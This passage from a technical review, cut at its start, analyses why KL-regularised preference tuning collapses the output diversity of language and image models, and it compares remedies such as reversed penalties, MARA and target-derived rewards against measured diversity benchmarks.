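A matching policy has r_i = log π_i plus a constant. The derivative of πR(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants do not affect the optimum, because averaging C₂/π over the outputs always gives kC₂. The remaining term, the average of −log π, is the policy's entropy. The policy should therefore maximise its average score plus its entropy, which is the same as using β = 1 and an even reference.

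A reference that gives every response equal probability works poorly for language, because most sequences of words are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues tuned the language model OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity (a measure that is usually low for natural text) was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard tuning. They then changed the regulariser to penalise unnatural responses heavily and match preferences only among the rest.

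With this version, the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the distribution implied by the reward model was 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, against 1.16 with standard tuning, and 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, against 2.23. These are clear improvements, but the policies were still far from matching that distribution, which came from a reward model and not from people.

Matching also assigns probability to each response separately, so an opinion that can be worded in more ways gets more probability in total. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and there are ten equally good ways to word A but only one way to word B. Each wording of A then gets 1.5 times the probability of B, and together the wordings of A get 94 per cent.

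### Reversing the penalty

KL(P‖Q) penalises missing modes much more than KL(Q‖P) does, so an obvious idea is to replace the penalty KL(π‖π₀) with KL(π₀‖π). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why this need not help. The penalty compares the policy with the reference, so it protects the reference's modes and not those of the judgement distribution. It also competes with the reward. The optimum becomes

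$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. For the 60 to 40 example with an even reference, the minority answer gets these probabilities:

| β | Usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀) | Reversed penalty, KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.012 |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general limit for the reversed penalty. If the best output beats every other by at least Δ, the others together get at most β(1 − π₀(best))/Δ of the probability. Their share shrinks in proportion to β, whereas under the usual penalty it shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

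The direction therefore matters, though it does not restore the 40 per cent. This is compatible with *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a well-chosen divergence is an effective way to keep reasoning models diverse.

When two outputs have equal rewards, neither penalty changes their relative probabilities. If the reference produces one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and coding, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1.

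GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks a good output z that is common under the reference. It then gives every output y with a reward above some threshold the new reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_0(z)-\log\pi_0(y)\big).$$

Inserting this into the formula for π_β cancels π₀(y), so all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. In a simple test, a language model was trained to answer either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. With the usual rewards, all but one run settled on a single answer, mostly 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often.

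An even split is a different goal from matching opinion. In the 60 to 40 example, MARA would split the answers 50 to 50 if both passed the threshold. If only A passed, MARA would do nothing to preserve B's share.

### Full support is not coverage

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that if the reference policy gives every output nonzero probability, the optimal policy under any positive KL penalty does too, and infers that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct because e^(r/β) is never zero.

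But full support only requires every answer to have some probability, which is a very weak condition. At β = 0.01, the minority answer in the example, which 40 per cent of people prefer, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. A system that answered a billion prompts a day would take about a million years to produce it once, so the policy has in effect dropped that mode despite having full support.

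### Collapse during training

The optimum describes where training should end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path towards it when there is no KL penalty. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i, and let its advantage a_i be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, then

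$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_ia_i-p_ja_j.$$

Each outcome's update is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so common outcomes become more likely relative to rare ones that are just as good. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 and a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has the remaining 0.25 and a reward of 0. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.25, but the first gets an update of 0.125 and the second gets 0.0625.

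Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting divergence as exponential, which overstates it. With only answers A and B, the right-hand side is 2p_A·p_B times the reward gap. This shrinks as the probability of B approaches zero, so the odds of A eventually grow linearly. If all outcomes have exactly the same reward, every advantage is zero and the exact gradient leaves the probabilities unchanged.

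They remove the extra factor by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Training then has a fixed point where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a grid with four equally good peaks, the standard algorithm, GRPO, concentrated on one peak and the corrected version covered all four.

Bradley-Terry scores would need converting before being used as rewards, because adding a constant to all of them changes their proportions. If responses A and B scored 0.405 and 0, the method would produce A every time, but if they scored 10.405 and 10, it would produce A 51 per cent of the time. Using e^r as the reward gives A the correct probability of 60 per cent in both cases. The method also estimates probabilities by counting repeated outcomes in a batch. If every response in the batch is worded differently, the correction multiplies all the rewards by the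 same number, so free text needs a rule for which responses count as the same.

A limited model can collapse even when the target is diverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. As β falls to zero, π_β approaches the reference restricted to valid outputs, which keeps all of them in their original proportions. If the model cannot represent this target, the objective at small β favours whichever distribution it can represent that produces valid outputs most often. That can mean repeating one valid output, which is easy to learn.

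Dymetman's example has 27 sequences of three symbols, and the nine whose first and last symbols match are valid. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol three times. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on a single sequence.

At the smallest values of β, the policy's total variation distance from the ideal target was about 0.67, although the same kind of model could reach 0.37. The version fitted by minimising KL(P‖Q) to the ideal target had better coverage but produced valid sequences only 39 per cent of the time. A larger model does not fully solve the problem, since a policy able to represent the target exactly also collapsed at small β when Dymetman trained it by gradient descent.

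### Choosing the target first

If penalised training always fits the policy to some target, one can choose the target P and derive the reward from it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the reward r(y) = β log(P(y)/π₀(y)) makes P the exact optimum. The reward is positive for outputs that are less likely under the reference policy π₀ than under P, and negative for those that are more likely. The difficulty is that computing this reward requires knowing P(y).

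Go, Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2023 to align language models by minimising an f-divergence to a target distribution. This differs from using an f-divergence to penalise departure from the reference model, which Xiao and colleagues showed does not remove the bias.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives the target from preferences. It assumes that there is an ideal policy π* and that people choose between outputs a and b according to

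$$\Pr(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{\pi^*(a)^\gamma}{\pi^*(a)^\gamma+\pi^*(b)^\gamma}.$$

If people prefer answer A to answer B 60 to 40, the ideal policy returns A 60 per cent of the time when γ = 1 and 98 per cent of the time when γ = 0.1. Comparisons cannot determine γ, because every value fits the same shares with a different π*. The developer has to choose it, just as they had to choose β before.

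The assumption is also subject to the limits of pairwise data. For the polarised population split between the rankings ABC and CBA, π* assigns each output a probability of one third, including B, which nobody ranks first.

Given the assumption, *Beyond RLHF* proves that its three training methods approach π* as the number of comparisons n grows. For the simplest, which maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, the bound on the estimated policy π̂ is

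$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The average runs over prompts x, and Π is a finite list of candidate policies that must include π*. The factor C is large if the compared responses rarely resemble those that π* would give. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound 100 times as large.

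Because the bound is on KL(π*‖π̂) and not the reverse, it guarantees coverage. A divergence of 0.02 on one prompt limits total variation, and therefore every KS distance, to 0.1. An average of 0.02 over prompts guarantees less. Reducing a 10 per cent mode to 0.1 per cent produces a divergence of at least 0.37 on that prompt, so the average still allows this on about 5 per cent of prompts.

One of the three methods is standard tuning with an added entropy term of weight γ. In a small simulation with random distributions, its error fell towards zero as n grew, whereas the error of standard tuning levelled off even with the best β. With the larger of two models, the added term raised the share of Reddit post summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones from 82 to 84 per cent. This comparison tests quality and does not show whether the policy reproduced the intended distribution.

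*MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2026) avoids optimising against a reward. It scores every training image with seven reward models and trains an image generator to take the desired scores as an input. If the generator learns its training data perfectly, drawing scores in the proportions found in that data recovers the data's full variety. But people usually request the highest scores, and the guarantee does not cover the variety of the images this produces.

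### What a KS objective would need

The KS distance could also be the policy's objective, but this would require a way to measure P and an ordering of the outputs. Both are available for a survey question with a fixed list of ordered answers.

For free text, the target in *Beyond RLHF* is proportional to e^(r/γ), and sampling from it is generally intractable. One could instead draw responses from the reference and weight them, but this works only if the reference covers the target. A mode with 10 per cent of the target's mass but 0.01 per cent of the reference's would appear about once in 10,000 draws from the reference.

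Responses also have no natural order, so the ordering would have to come from a critic, or from a classifier that sorts responses by the opinion they express. Ordering them by reward would not work, because two opposed answers that are equally popular have the same score. A policy that always returned one of them would have a KS distance of zero from a target that splits evenly between them.

The training step itself would be simple. Let A be the region with the largest gap, Q the policy's distribution and θ its weights. With A held fixed,

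$$\nabla_\theta\,|Q(A)-P(A)|=\operatorname{sign}\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)\;\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}\big[\mathbf 1[y\in A]\,\nabla_\theta\log Q(y)\big].$$

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for outputs in A when the policy produces too few of them and −1 when it produces too many. In the 60 to 40 example, answer A would earn a positive reward until its share reached 60 per cent and a negative one above that, whereas a fixed preference score would stay the same whatever the share.

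### Measured losses of diversity

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of diversity in image models in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that ask for specific faces, artistic styles, layouts and kinds of lighting or tone, with a separate diversity score for each group. They used four methods to tune the image model FLUX.1 against HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences for images. Lower scores are better for faces, and higher scores are better in the other columns.

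| Model | Preference score | Faces | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods with the highest preference scores lost diversity on every measure, and Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style score. SRPO kept most of its diversity, but its preference score fell below that of the untuned model. D²-Align, proposed by Chen and colleagues, raised the preference score and all four diversity scores. It first learns to correct the reward model's biases, such as higher scores for glossy images, so its success suggests that those biases, rather than optimisation itself, caused part of the loss.

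These scores measure whether a model can still produce varied images when prompted to. Variation among its images for a single prompt is closer to covering a judgement distribution, but the scores do not measure it.

For language models, the effect on diversity depends on how diversity is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues tuned a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a reward model and tested it on creative questions. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms, and the last two rows show MARA with each direction of the KL penalty.

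| Model | Reward on test questions | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Standard tuning made the answers more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. The number of distinct kinds of answer changed little relative to the standard error of about 0.25. MARA with the reversed penalty produced more kinds of answer, but neither version restored the lost variety of meaning.

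Reasoning models also lose diversity when tuned. Li and colleagues describe how tuning often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

Studies of the opinions that language models express bear most closely on minority views. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and others, which found that the models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99 per cent.
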